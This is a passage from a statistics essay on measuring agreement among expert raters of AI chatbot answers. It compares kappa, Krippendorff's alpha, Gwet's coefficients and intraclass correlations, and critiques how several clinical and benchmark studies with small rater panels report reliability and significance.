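$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, o_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, e_{ab}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ab}$ is the share of suggestions that one rater scores $a$ and the other scores $b$, $e_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ab}$ is the penalty for the gap between $a$ and $b$, which is zero when the scores match. The penalty for a two-point gap is twice that for a one-point gap with linear weights and four times with quadratic weights.

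The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. In the three-rater table, rater A scored every suggestion one point higher than rater B. Their kappa is −0.33 without weights, 0.11 with linear weights and 0.50 with quadratic weights. Readers cannot interpret a "weighted kappa" unless the report names the weights.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

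$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same suggestion, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, and has separate measures of disagreement for labels, ranks and numbers. For the three-rater table, alpha is −0.22 if the scores are treated as labels and 0.21 if they are treated as numbers. The second value is higher because a one-point difference then counts as less disagreement than a two-point difference.

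Alpha also treats raters as interchangeable, since it pools everyone's scores to estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa instead estimates it from each rater's own distribution of scores. When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts on many suggestions, the two coefficients are usually close unless one rater accepts far more suggestions than the other.

### When almost every verdict is the same

Suppose two experts rate 100 suggestions in each of two studies, deciding whether to accept each one. Nearly all the suggestions are acceptable in the first study, and about half are in the second. The experts agree on 90 suggestions in each study.

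| | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly acceptable set | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Mixed set | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each expert accepts five of the ten suggestions they disagree on, so in the mostly acceptable set each accepts 95 in total. Chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and the observed 0.90 is just below that. In the mixed set each expert accepts 50, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.80$.

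This drop in kappa is well known, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls it a paradox. It looks less strange given which suggestions the experts rejected. Each expert rejected five of the 100 suggestions in the mostly acceptable set, and they had no rejections in common. They could therefore disagree on at most ten suggestions, so their 90% agreement was the lowest possible. If the experts were meant to catch bad suggestions, their verdicts are no evidence that they were looking for the same thing. But if the study was only meant to establish whether most suggestions were acceptable, the relevant result is that both experts accepted 95% of them, which a kappa of −0.05 hides.

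*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in real data. Two vascular surgeons scored how well 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions followed clinical guidelines. After a senior surgeon settled the disagreements, 107 of the 110 answers had the top score. The two surgeons had given the same score 98.2% of the time, but their weighted kappa was 0.491, with a confidence interval from −0.019 to 1.000.

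Agreement of 98.2% means that the surgeons differed on two answers. Kappa is 0.491 if both marked down one particular answer and each also marked down one that the other had passed. Kappa would then depend entirely on three answers. If one surgeon had passed the answer that both marked down, agreement would have dropped only to 97.3%, but kappa would have dropped to about −0.01. The confidence interval is so wide because kappa depends on so few answers. Neither the 98.2% nor the 0.491 shows whether these surgeons could recognise a bad answer, because they saw hardly any.

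### The argument over Gwet's coefficients

Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy for kappa's behaviour with lopsided verdicts. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

$$AC1 = \frac{p_a - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. With $K$ categories, the chance term is the sum of $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ over all categories, divided by $K-1$. A related coefficient, AC2, gives partial credit when the two ratings are close, so it suits ordered scales.

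Gwet derives $\gamma$ by assuming that a rater is certain about most subjects and flips a fair coin for the rest. When at least one of two raters flips a coin, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts split, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$. A panel that accepts half of the suggestions might be guessing a lot, while one that accepts 95% probably isn't. Because of that 50% agreement rate, $\gamma$ is half of this estimate.

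AC1 has the advantage of avoiding an odd feature of kappa. Cohen's chance term is correct for two raters whose verdicts are unrelated, but the verdicts of experts who read the same suggestion carefully are related, and Gwet argues that the term then has no particular meaning. In the mostly acceptable set, kappa counts 90.5% agreement as the level expected by chance, even if both experts had excellent reasons for accepting those suggestions. AC1 is also close to kappa when verdicts are balanced, as in the handbook example of 100 subjects, where AC1 is 0.50 and kappa is 0.51.

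Kappa and AC1 can differ enough to change how a result is described. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. One set of ratings had a kappa of 0.565, which they called moderate, and an AC1 of 0.757, which they called substantial. They favoured AC1, though Gwet, who devised it, was one of the four authors.

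Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As verdicts become more lopsided, raters agree by chance more often, so a coefficient that corrects for chance should fall if observed agreement stays the same, but AC1 rises. In their example, two raters each give a positive verdict 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

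The table of 100 suggestions strengthens the objection. Two raters who each accepted 95% of suggestions at random would agree on 90.5% of them on average, which gives an AC1 of about 0.90. The experts' AC1 was slightly lower, at 0.89, so a high AC1 alone can't rule out that the raters accepted nearly everything without much thought.

A table of verdicts doesn't record why raters gave them, as Gwet acknowledges in his chapter, so the data can't settle how much of the agreement was luck. Gwet could reply that experts don't accept 95% of suggestions at random, which is usually true, but AC1 still relies on the assumption that lopsided verdicts reflect confident judgement. That assumption is reasonable if there is other evidence that the raters were careful, such as good performance on planted items with known answers. Without such evidence, AC1 adds little to the percent agreement.

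When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts, the practical solution is to report four counts: both accept, both reject, only the first accepts, and only the second accepts. Readers can then calculate any of these coefficients and, more usefully, see how many bad suggestions the experts had a chance to disagree about.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between suggestions. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a crossed design. The paper's model breaks down a score as described earlier, except that it combines a rater's particular reaction and momentary error into a single remainder.

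Write $\sigma_Q^2$ for the variance in quality between suggestions, $\sigma_L^2$ for the variance in leniency between raters, and $\sigma_R^2$ for the variance of the remainder. Then

$$ICC(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_R^2}, \qquad ICC(2,k) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + (\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_R^2)/k}$$

ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of one rater's score, and ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of $k$ raters' scores. The 2 stands for a two-way random-effects model, which treats the raters as a sample from a larger population of similar raters. Both are absolute-agreement coefficients, so differences in leniency between raters lower them. A consistency ICC leaves out the leniency variance, $\sigma_L^2$.

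Researchers estimate these variances from three quantities called mean squares. With $n$ suggestions and $k$ raters:

- $MS_S$ is $k/(n-1)$ times the sum of squared differences between each suggestion's mean and the overall mean. It estimates $k\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_R^2$.
- $MS_R$ is $n/(k-1)$ times the sum of squared differences between each rater's mean and the overall mean. It estimates $n\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_R^2$.
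- $MS_E$ is the squared variation left after removing both effects, divided by $(n-1)(k-1)$. It estimates $\sigma_R^2$.

Substituting them gives the formulas that software uses:

$$ICC(2,1) = \frac{MS_S - MS_E}{MS_S + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}$$

$$ICC(2,k) = \frac{MS_S - MS_E}{MS_S + \frac{1}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}$$

In the three-rater table, the suggestions' means are 4, 3, 2 and 3, and the overall mean is 3, so $MS_S = \frac{3}{3}(1+0+1+0) = 2$. The raters' means are 4, 3 and 2, so $MS_R = \frac{4}{2}(1+0+1) = 4$. The raters differ only in leniency, so $MS_E = 0$. The absolute-agreement ICC is $2/(2 + 0 + \frac{3}{4}\times 4) = 0.40$ for one rater and $2/(2 + \frac{1}{4}\times 4) = 0.67$ for the mean of all three. The consistency ICC omits the leniency term, so it is $2/2 = 1$.

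One set of twelve scores can therefore produce almost any impression:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact percent agreement | How often two raters give the same score | 0% |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic (A and B only) | How far two raters beat chance, with partial credit for near misses | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical | How much closer scores for one suggestion are than scores picked at random | 0.21 |
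| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | How well one rater's score separates suggestions, counting leniency as error | 0.40 |
| ICC(2,3), absolute agreement | The same for the average of three raters | 0.67 |
| ICC, consistency | How well raters' scores separate suggestions once leniency is ignored | 1.00 |

*How much habituation is enough?* (2026) lists the usual questions for choosing an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC): whether the design needs a one-way or two-way model, whether differences between the raters' averages matter, and whether the study will use individual raters' scores or the mean across raters. A one-way model is for studies in which different raters score different suggestions. It can't separate a rater's leniency from other error.

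Whether differences in rater leniency should count as error depends on the conclusion the ratings are meant to support. A consistency ICC suits a comparison of two systems scored by the same raters, because leniency affects both systems' scores equally and cancels out. An absolute-agreement ICC is needed when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, such as releasing any answer that scores at least 4.

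### Why uniformly good suggestions lower reliability

Every ICC has the variation between suggestions in its numerator. If the suggestions are all about equally good, there is little of that variation, and even small errors make up most of the variation in scores, so the ICC is low.

Suppose a rater's score typically misses a suggestion's quality by half a point, so that leniency and the remainder have a combined variance of 0.25. In a varied set, with a standard deviation in quality of 1 point, ICC(2,1) is $1/(1+0.25) = 0.80$. In a uniformly good set, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, it is $0.0625/(0.0625+0.25) = 0.20$, even though the raters' errors are just as large in both cases. A researcher could therefore raise the coefficient by adding a few terrible suggestions, without improving the raters.

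An ICC therefore reflects both the raters and the set of suggestions. As AI systems improve and more of their answers deserve top marks, coefficients may fall even if experts judge as well as ever. A low ICC in a study of good answers could result from careless rating or from the answers being good, and readers can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

A narrow range of scores doesn't always produce a low coefficient, though, because raters may also differ less within it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, had three specialists score 120 chatbot answers about an autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. The six chatbots' average safety scores ranged only from 3.85 to 3.98 out of 5, but the single-rater ICC for safety was 0.678. Average scores for humanity, meaning attention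 to the patient's feelings and dignity, ranged more widely, from 2.90 to 4.50, but the ICC was lower, at 0.535.

The averages and standard deviations for safety are consistent with 336 of the 360 ratings being a 4 and the other 24 a 3. The specialists must have given many of those 3s to the same answers, or the ICC would have been much lower. Humanity ratings varied more between answers, but the specialists also disagreed more. The ICC is higher for safety, but it depends on which answers happened to receive about two dozen ratings of 3.

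### Coefficients in three clinical studies

Li and colleagues report two ICCs for each criterion. Those for a single specialist's scores range from 0.535 to 0.759, and those for the average of the three specialists' scores range from 0.775 to 0.904. Both sets are correct, but the second is higher because averaging cancels some of each specialist's leniency and error, so the panel's mean separates answers better than any one member's score. The higher figures apply if the study draws its conclusions from the panel's averages, but they would mislead a clinic that planned to have one specialist check each answer.

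The paper also reports the model and its use of absolute agreement, details that many studies omit. Only the panel values for completeness and safety exceed 0.85, although the text incorrectly states that all of them do. Accuracy is 0.842, readability is 0.803 and humanity is 0.775.

*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) shows how different coefficients can give different impressions of one study. Four oncologists rated on a 4-point scale how far they agreed that an AI's treatment recommendation matched a hospital tumour board's decision. The study covered 151 patients and four AI models. Gwet's AC2 was 0.704, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.633 and Cronbach's alpha was 0.76.

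About 87% of the scores were a 3 or a 4. When scores are bunched like this, a Gwet coefficient will usually be higher than Krippendorff's alpha, for the same reason that AC1 exceeds kappa when nearly every verdict is "accept". Here the gap is modest, but the two coefficients fall on either side of 0.667. Researchers in content analysis, where Krippendorff's alpha is most common, often treat that value as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

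If the oncologists are its items, Cronbach's alpha equals the consistency ICC for their average score, so differences in leniency don't lower it and averaging four raters raises it. A value of 0.76 for the average of four raters corresponds to about 0.44 for a single rater. That is hard to reconcile with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.633, which describes individual scores and should be lower still because differences in leniency reduce it. Perhaps the calculation of Cronbach's alpha used the scoring domains as items, or grouped the ratings differently. The methods section names the three coefficients but gives neither the weights for AC2 nor the items for Cronbach's alpha, so a reader can't check either explanation.

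Babic and colleagues conclude that inconsistency among the oncologists is unlikely to be the main explanation for the differences between models. They may well be right, but the evidence for this is mostly that all four oncologists scored every model on the same patients, and the coefficients add little to it.

Papers sometimes report impossible values of kappa, which cannot be lower than −1. Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, asked eight plastic surgeons to judge three chatbots' answers to 40 questions from patients about rebuilding a breast with tissue from the abdomen. They report a "Cohen's kappa" of −73.428 for which answer was the most correct and easiest to understand, −22.342 for which belonged in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for which was the least helpful or potentially problematic. They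 interpret these values as signs that the surgeons' judgements differed.

Kappa can't go below −1, and it reaches −1 only when two raters disagree on everything and each accepts exactly half. Lopsided verdicts raise the chance term but also force the raters to agree more often, so the lowest possible kappa is closer to zero. In the mostly acceptable set of 100 suggestions, it was −0.05. Cohen's kappa is defined for two raters, and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated for eight.

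The software may have calculated Cronbach's alpha instead of kappa. Alpha has no lower limit and becomes strongly negative when items move in opposite directions. For each question, a surgeon chose one of the three chatbots, so choosing one meant not choosing the other two. Treating the chatbots as the items could then produce values like −73. Whatever the cause, the same procedure produced the paper's most favourable figure, a kappa of 0.963 for accuracy, so that figure can't be trusted as evidence of the "excellent agreement" the paper reports.

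### What a report needs to state

Readers can interpret a coefficient only if they know which version it is. For an ICC, they need to know the model, whether it measures absolute agreement or consistency, and whether it applies to one rater or to the panel's mean. For weighted kappa and AC2, they need to know the weights, and for Krippendorff's alpha, whether the scores were treated as labels, ranks or numbers. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease, reports its coefficients clearly. It gives ICC(2,1) values of 0.552 to 0.855 for one rater and ICC(2,5) values of 0.860 to 0.967 for the mean of five, with the number of raters and of fully rated answers in the same table.

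The reader also needs to know how the scores were produced. The standard guideline, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, dates from 2011, and Pittelkow and colleagues are preparing an update. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment* turns the 2011 version into a checklist for judging studies, covering how researchers chose the subjects, how widely the subjects varied, the raters' expertise, whether they rated independently, the timing, and how missing ratings were handled. For AI suggestions, independence means calculating the coefficient from scores given before any discussion. The coefficient also needs a confidence interval, as the kappa of 0.491 from the vascular study shows.

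Most reports would be much easier to interpret if they also gave the typical gap between two raters in points and a count of how often raters used each point on the scale, which shows bunching. A reader can judge whether a half-point gap matters on a 5-point scale, but an ICC of 0.20 could come from careful raters scoring uniformly good suggestions or from careless raters scoring varied ones.

Many papers instead attach a word such as "good" or "substantial" to the coefficient. The best-known labels, which Landis and Koch published for kappa in 1977, call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. Other scales draw them elsewhere, so an ICC of 0.775, like the panel's value for humanity in the neuromyelitis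 study, is "excellent" on one popular scale and only "good" on another. The melanoma study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.633 would be "substantial" by Landis and Koch's labels, although it falls below the usual minimum for alpha. Vach and Gerke warn against applying the kappa labels to AC1, because AC1 tends to be higher than kappa for the same verdicts. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

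Even an agreed set of labels cannot determine whether a coefficient is high enough, because that depends on the decision. Raters who typically miss by half a point could easily score a suggestion with a true quality of 4 as 3.5 or 4.5, which is too imprecise for approving or rejecting individual suggestions near a cut-off of 4. But if the same raters score 400 suggestions from each of two systems, and their errors are independent from one suggestion to the next, the rater error in each system's average is only about 0.025 points. Those scores could reveal a difference of 0.1 between the systems, even if the ICC was a "poor" 0.20 because both wrote uniformly good suggestions.

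## What a panel of two to five raters can support

Suppose three physicians score answers from two AI systems and give system X the higher average. Enough scored answers will settle whether these three prefer X. Most readers want to know whether physicians like them would also prefer X, because other physicians will be using the system. For that question, the three are a sample of their profession, and the sample stays at three however many answers they score.

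### Fixed and random raters

An analysis treats raters as fixed if its conclusions cover only the people on the panel, and as random if it treats them as a sample from a larger population. A fixed-rater result may still apply to new suggestions, but only as the same people would score them. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* points out that treating raters as fixed makes sense when no other raters are of interest. For example, if a clinic's three specialists will be the only users of a system, the clinic doesn't need to know what other specialists think of its suggestions.

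Researchers in medical imaging make the same choice when several radiologists read the same scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers, preferably more, if the conclusions are meant to apply to readers in general. For smaller panels, it recommends a fixed-reader analysis.

Whether an analysis treats raters as fixed or random can change the findings. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, four experienced chest radiologists and a trainee judged the quality of CT images. The researchers treated the readers as fixed because there were so few, then repeated the analysis treating them as random. The confidence intervals widened, and for full-dose images the difference between one version of the AI method and the older method was no longer significant on two of the questions.

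A random-rater analysis assumes that the raters come from an unlimited pool of interchangeable raters, as *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains. But expert panels often consist of colleagues or co-authors, as in Krichevsky and colleagues' drug-information study, whose three raters were also co-authors. People who trained together probably differ less from one another than experts across the profession do. If so, even a random-rater analysis makes the result look more certain than it is.

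### Predicting how a larger panel would do

Researchers can estimate how much a different panel would help by using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963. In a generalizability study, or G study, several raters score the same suggestions, and the researcher splits the variance of the scores by source, such as differences between suggestions or between raters. In a decision study, or D study, the researcher uses those variances to predict the reliability of other designs. With human raters, the usual purpose is to choose how many raters, items and occasions to include, given what the available resources allow, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026).

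The simplest prediction of this kind is older than the theory. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published it in 1910. If one rater's scores have reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ similar raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

This is the ICC for a panel's mean, rewritten in terms of the ICC for one rater. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

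If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, the absolute-agreement value for the made-up table of three raters, then the average score of two raters has a reliability of 0.57. Reliability rises to 0.67 with three raters, 0.73 with four and 0.77 with five. The second rater adds 0.17 and the fifth only 0.04. A panel needs six raters to reach 0.80 and 14 to reach 0.90.

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a panel of four school-counselling experts who all rated the same 24 sessions. The ICC was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the average of four. These figures have to fit the Spearman-Brown formula because both are calculated from the same variances, so their agreement doesn't test it. A test would involve recruiting more experts and checking whether the larger panel was as reliable as the formula predicted.

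A D study also depends on accurate variance estimates. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied the theory to 120 essays by learners of Chinese, scored by two human raters and seven AI models. They treated the raters as random. But two people provide only one comparison for estimating how much human raters differ in leniency, so the data gave little basis for predicting how much a new pair would differ.

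### More suggestions or more raters

Spearman and Brown's formula describes how well a panel tells individual suggestions apart. A comparison of two systems depends on the number of suggestions as well. Suppose systems X and Y answer the same $n$ questions, giving $n$ suggestions each, and all $k$ raters score every answer. For each rater and question, subtract Y's score from X's. The rater's leniency cancels, but the difference still varies for three reasons:

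- Raters have personal system preferences, such as a liking for the one with the more reassuring prose. Call the variance of these preferences between raters $\sigma^2_{\text{pref}}$.
- X's lead is larger on some questions than on others, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$.
- Everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a rater's reaction to one particular answer, has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{res}}$.

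The average difference between the systems then has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pref}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{nk}$$

The first term does not contain $n$, so rating more suggestions will not shrink it. If two people on the panel happen to like reassuring prose, they will still like it however many suggestions they rate. A fixed-rater analysis leaves this term out because its results apply only to the raters on the panel.

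The table uses illustrative variances of 0.25 for preferences, 1 for questions and 1 for the residual. A preference variance of 0.25 means that a rater's leaning towards one system typically differs from the average leaning by half a point.

| Raters | Questions | Pairs of scores | Standard error for these raters | Standard error for experts of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
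| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With three raters, increasing the number of questions from 100 to 1,000 lowers the standard error for experts in general only from 0.31 to 0.29. Ten raters with 100 questions lower it to 0.19 with a third as many ratings. Three raters with 100 questions (first row) and ten raters with 30 questions (third row) require the same number of ratings, but the first design is more precise for claims about the panel itself and the second for claims about the profession.

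*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports an extreme case from its own benchmark. Eight language models summed up 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Three fluent speakers, who were not experts in a technical field, scored every result from 1 to 5, giving 2,320 scores each. The differences between systems had a p-value below $10^{-16}$ when the analysis treated raters as fixed, but 0.76 when it treated them as random.

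The raters disagreed about which systems were good. One rater's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of emojis each system used, while another's had a weak negative correlation. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with the full panel, but first without one of the raters and last without another.

In their D study, Sadab and Sakhawat estimate the reliability of the system averages at 0.336. They calculate that 27 raters would raise it to 0.8, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough to reach that level. Even 27 is probably too low, because the 0.336 estimate appears to count all the observed variation between systems as real. The systems' averages differed by no more than the raters' disagreements alone could have produced, so the usual estimate of the true variance between systems is zero.

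### The penalty for a very small panel

The table above assumes known variances. A real study has to estimate from its own raters how much preferences vary, and three raters give a poor estimate. An analyst can allow for this by subtracting each rater's average score for Y from their average score for X and applying a t-test to the $k$ differences. The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus the standard error times a critical value of $t$, which is 1.96 for a very large panel and much higher for a small one.

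| Raters | Critical $t$ | Average gap needed for significance, in standard deviations between raters | Two-sided p-value if all raters favour X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 0.002 |

With three raters and 100 questions, the standard error of 0.31 gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, a third of the range of a 5-point scale. Using ten raters reduces the margin to about 0.4 points.

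The last column comes from the sign test, which uses the number of raters who favour X but not the size of each rater's gap. If experts were equally likely to favour either system, four of them would all favour the same one an eighth of the time. Even a unanimous panel of five or fewer cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with this test.

The t-test can reach it, because it also accounts for how large and how similar the gaps are. Four raters who favour X by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points give much better evidence than four who favour it by 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 2.2. But the t-test assumes that preferences across the profession roughly follow a bell curve, and four raters are too few to check that.

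### The audiologist study

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that takes a patient's history, interprets hearing tests and recommends treatment. The system and a pool of 17 practising audiologists held text consultations with a simulated patient in 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. The result depended on scores from four raters, some of whom had also contributed consultations to the human pool. Two of the four scored each transcript on a 21-item rubric without knowing its source, and nobody scored their own consultation.

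The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the humans 2.96. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, and the difference had a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-20}$. The ICC was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two. All four raters favoured the AI:

| Rater | Cases in which they scored both consultations | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28 | 1.19 |
| R2 | 30 | 0.64 |
| R3 (Chinese cases only) | 26 | 2.34 |
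| R4 | 31 | 1.38 |

The tiny p-value comes from a test that treats the 58 cases as the sample. It shows that the AI's lead is not an accident of which cases the researchers picked, as long as the same raters do the scoring, but it does not show whether other raters would agree. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a review of methods in psychology, warns that tests can be seriously biased if they treat only one factor as a sample when a study has two. Li, Mo and colleagues also report a sign test in which the AI won 107 of 115 comparisons, with a p-value below $10^{-20}$, but all the comparisons came from the same four people, so this test has the same limit.

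Treating the raters as the sample gives a much weaker result. The AI's lead averages 1.39 points across the four raters, with a standard deviation of 0.71 and a standard error of 0.35. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.5 points, while a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. These figures are rough because the raters scored different sets of cases and R3 saw none in English. Without R3, the lead averages 1.07 points across the other three raters, with a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0.

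Li, Mo and colleagues also removed each rater in turn and recalculated the result. The lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60, and they conclude that the finding is robust to rater identity. The check rules out the possibility that a single enthusiastic rater produced the whole effect. Passing it is worthwhile, since the emoji benchmark failed the same check. But every version of the analysis uses three of the same four people, so it can't show what scores a fifth audiologist would give.

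The study makes it likely that another panel of audiologists using this rubric would also favour the AI, but it is weak evidence of how large the lead would be. The AI's lead in R3's ratings is nearly four times its lead in R2's, and Li, Mo and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether R3 was harsher or, as a native speaker, better at noticing faults. Removing R3 lowers the lead in Chinese cases from 1.75 to about 1.3, against 0.91 in English cases, so roughly half of the apparent difference between the languages depended on R3.

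The 17 audiologists who held the consultations are also a small sample, and most of them contributed several transcripts, which the main test treats as independent. More raters would not solve either problem, nor would they change the fact that the researchers had used the same rubric to develop the AI's instructions.

The study would have been more informative if it had divided its 232 ratings among eight raters instead of four, so that each gave about 29 ratings instead of 58. If preferences varied as much among the eight as they did among the four, the margin of error on the lead would have dropped from about 1.1 points to about 0.6. The only extra work would have been recruiting four more audiologists and giving them the one-hour training session.

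### How many ratings each item needs

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated studies to find out how many ratings each item needs. Their simulator, built from real ratings of toxic and offensive comments, generates human ratings, outputs from an ideal model that follow the same pattern, and outputs from a slightly worse model. They then checked whether a significance test could tell the two models apart.

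Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item when the measure was mean absolute error (the average distance between the model's mean score and the human mean). For a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with up to 100 ratings each were often better.

The best balance between more items and more ratings per item depends on the measure. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which one model came closer to the human mean, extra items helped more than extra ratings. A small change in an item's mean usually doesn't change which model is closer, so making the mean more precise helps little.

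These numbers don't translate directly into a required panel size for expert advice. The simulated models predicted a crowd's ratings on a subject where people differ widely, not the correctness of something like a drug dose. Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as independent, as if no rater scored more than one item, whereas in an expert panel the same few people score every item.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated studies by drawing conversations and raters at random from the data. In one version, they used the same raters for every conversation. In the other, they drew raters again for each conversation, which kept any one person's rating habits from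 carrying through the whole simulated study.

Ignoring which rater gave each rating made results look more significant than they should have. With 5,000 ratings, the lowest p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 without rater identities and 0.045 with them. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. More raters per item did not always help. For accuracy in that dataset, the design that needed the fewest ratings used one rating per comment, whether or not the analysis accounted for batches.

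The change from 0.019 to 0.045 is much smaller than the one in the emoji benchmark, where the p-value rose from below $10^{-16}$ to 0.76. One reason is probably that the accuracy result used 40 raters per conversation, so the choice of raters added little error. Another is that Pandita and colleagues made the worse model by randomly changing some of its responses, so the simulated raters had no personal preference for one model's style.

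Planning formulas for pairwise judgements often make the same assumption of independence. Lee (2026) estimates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that detecting a 56% preference for one system takes about 731 independent judgements. Lee notes that any dependence between judgements makes detection harder, so 731 judgements from three people would provide less evidence than one judgement from each of 731 people.

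### The case for a few careful experts

Some researchers would rather have three experts who check every claim than thirty who skim, and they may be right. Averaging removes errors that differ between raters but leaves errors that they share. If each rater's score is off by a shared amount $b$ plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ raters has an expected squared error of

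$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Suppose hurried raters all miss a plausible false claim and, on average, score an answer 0.4 points too high. The expected squared error of their mean score can't fall below 0.16, even with a thousand raters. For three careful raters who catch the claim, and whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.08. Checking takes time, as it did for Cooper and colleagues' raters, and a study may not be able to get that much time from a large panel.

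*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) provides evidence that a better rating protocol can reduce the number of judges needed, although its judges were language models. On the MT-Bench questions, judges with a generic rubric and a scale from 0 to 5 would have needed a panel of 18 to distinguish systems with a reliability of 0.8. With the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers, three judges were enough. The choice of judges also mattered. The full panel of nine included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. Restricting it to six current models raised the highest reliability a single judge could reach on MT-Bench, given unlimited questions, from 0.60 to 0.80.

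A careful protocol can make up for a small panel if it reduces the differences between raters' personal preferences, but making each rater more consistent does little. In the example with three raters and 100 questions, the standard error stays at 0.31 even if the residual variance falls from 1 to zero, because nearly all of the error comes from personal preferences. If reference answers and a clear rubric instead lead the raters to judge the systems by the same standard, so that the preference variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the standard error falls to 0.13. That is lower than the 0.19 from ten raters who keep their preferences. Adding questions also becomes worthwhile again, since using 1,000 would reduce the three-rater panel's standard error to 0.07.

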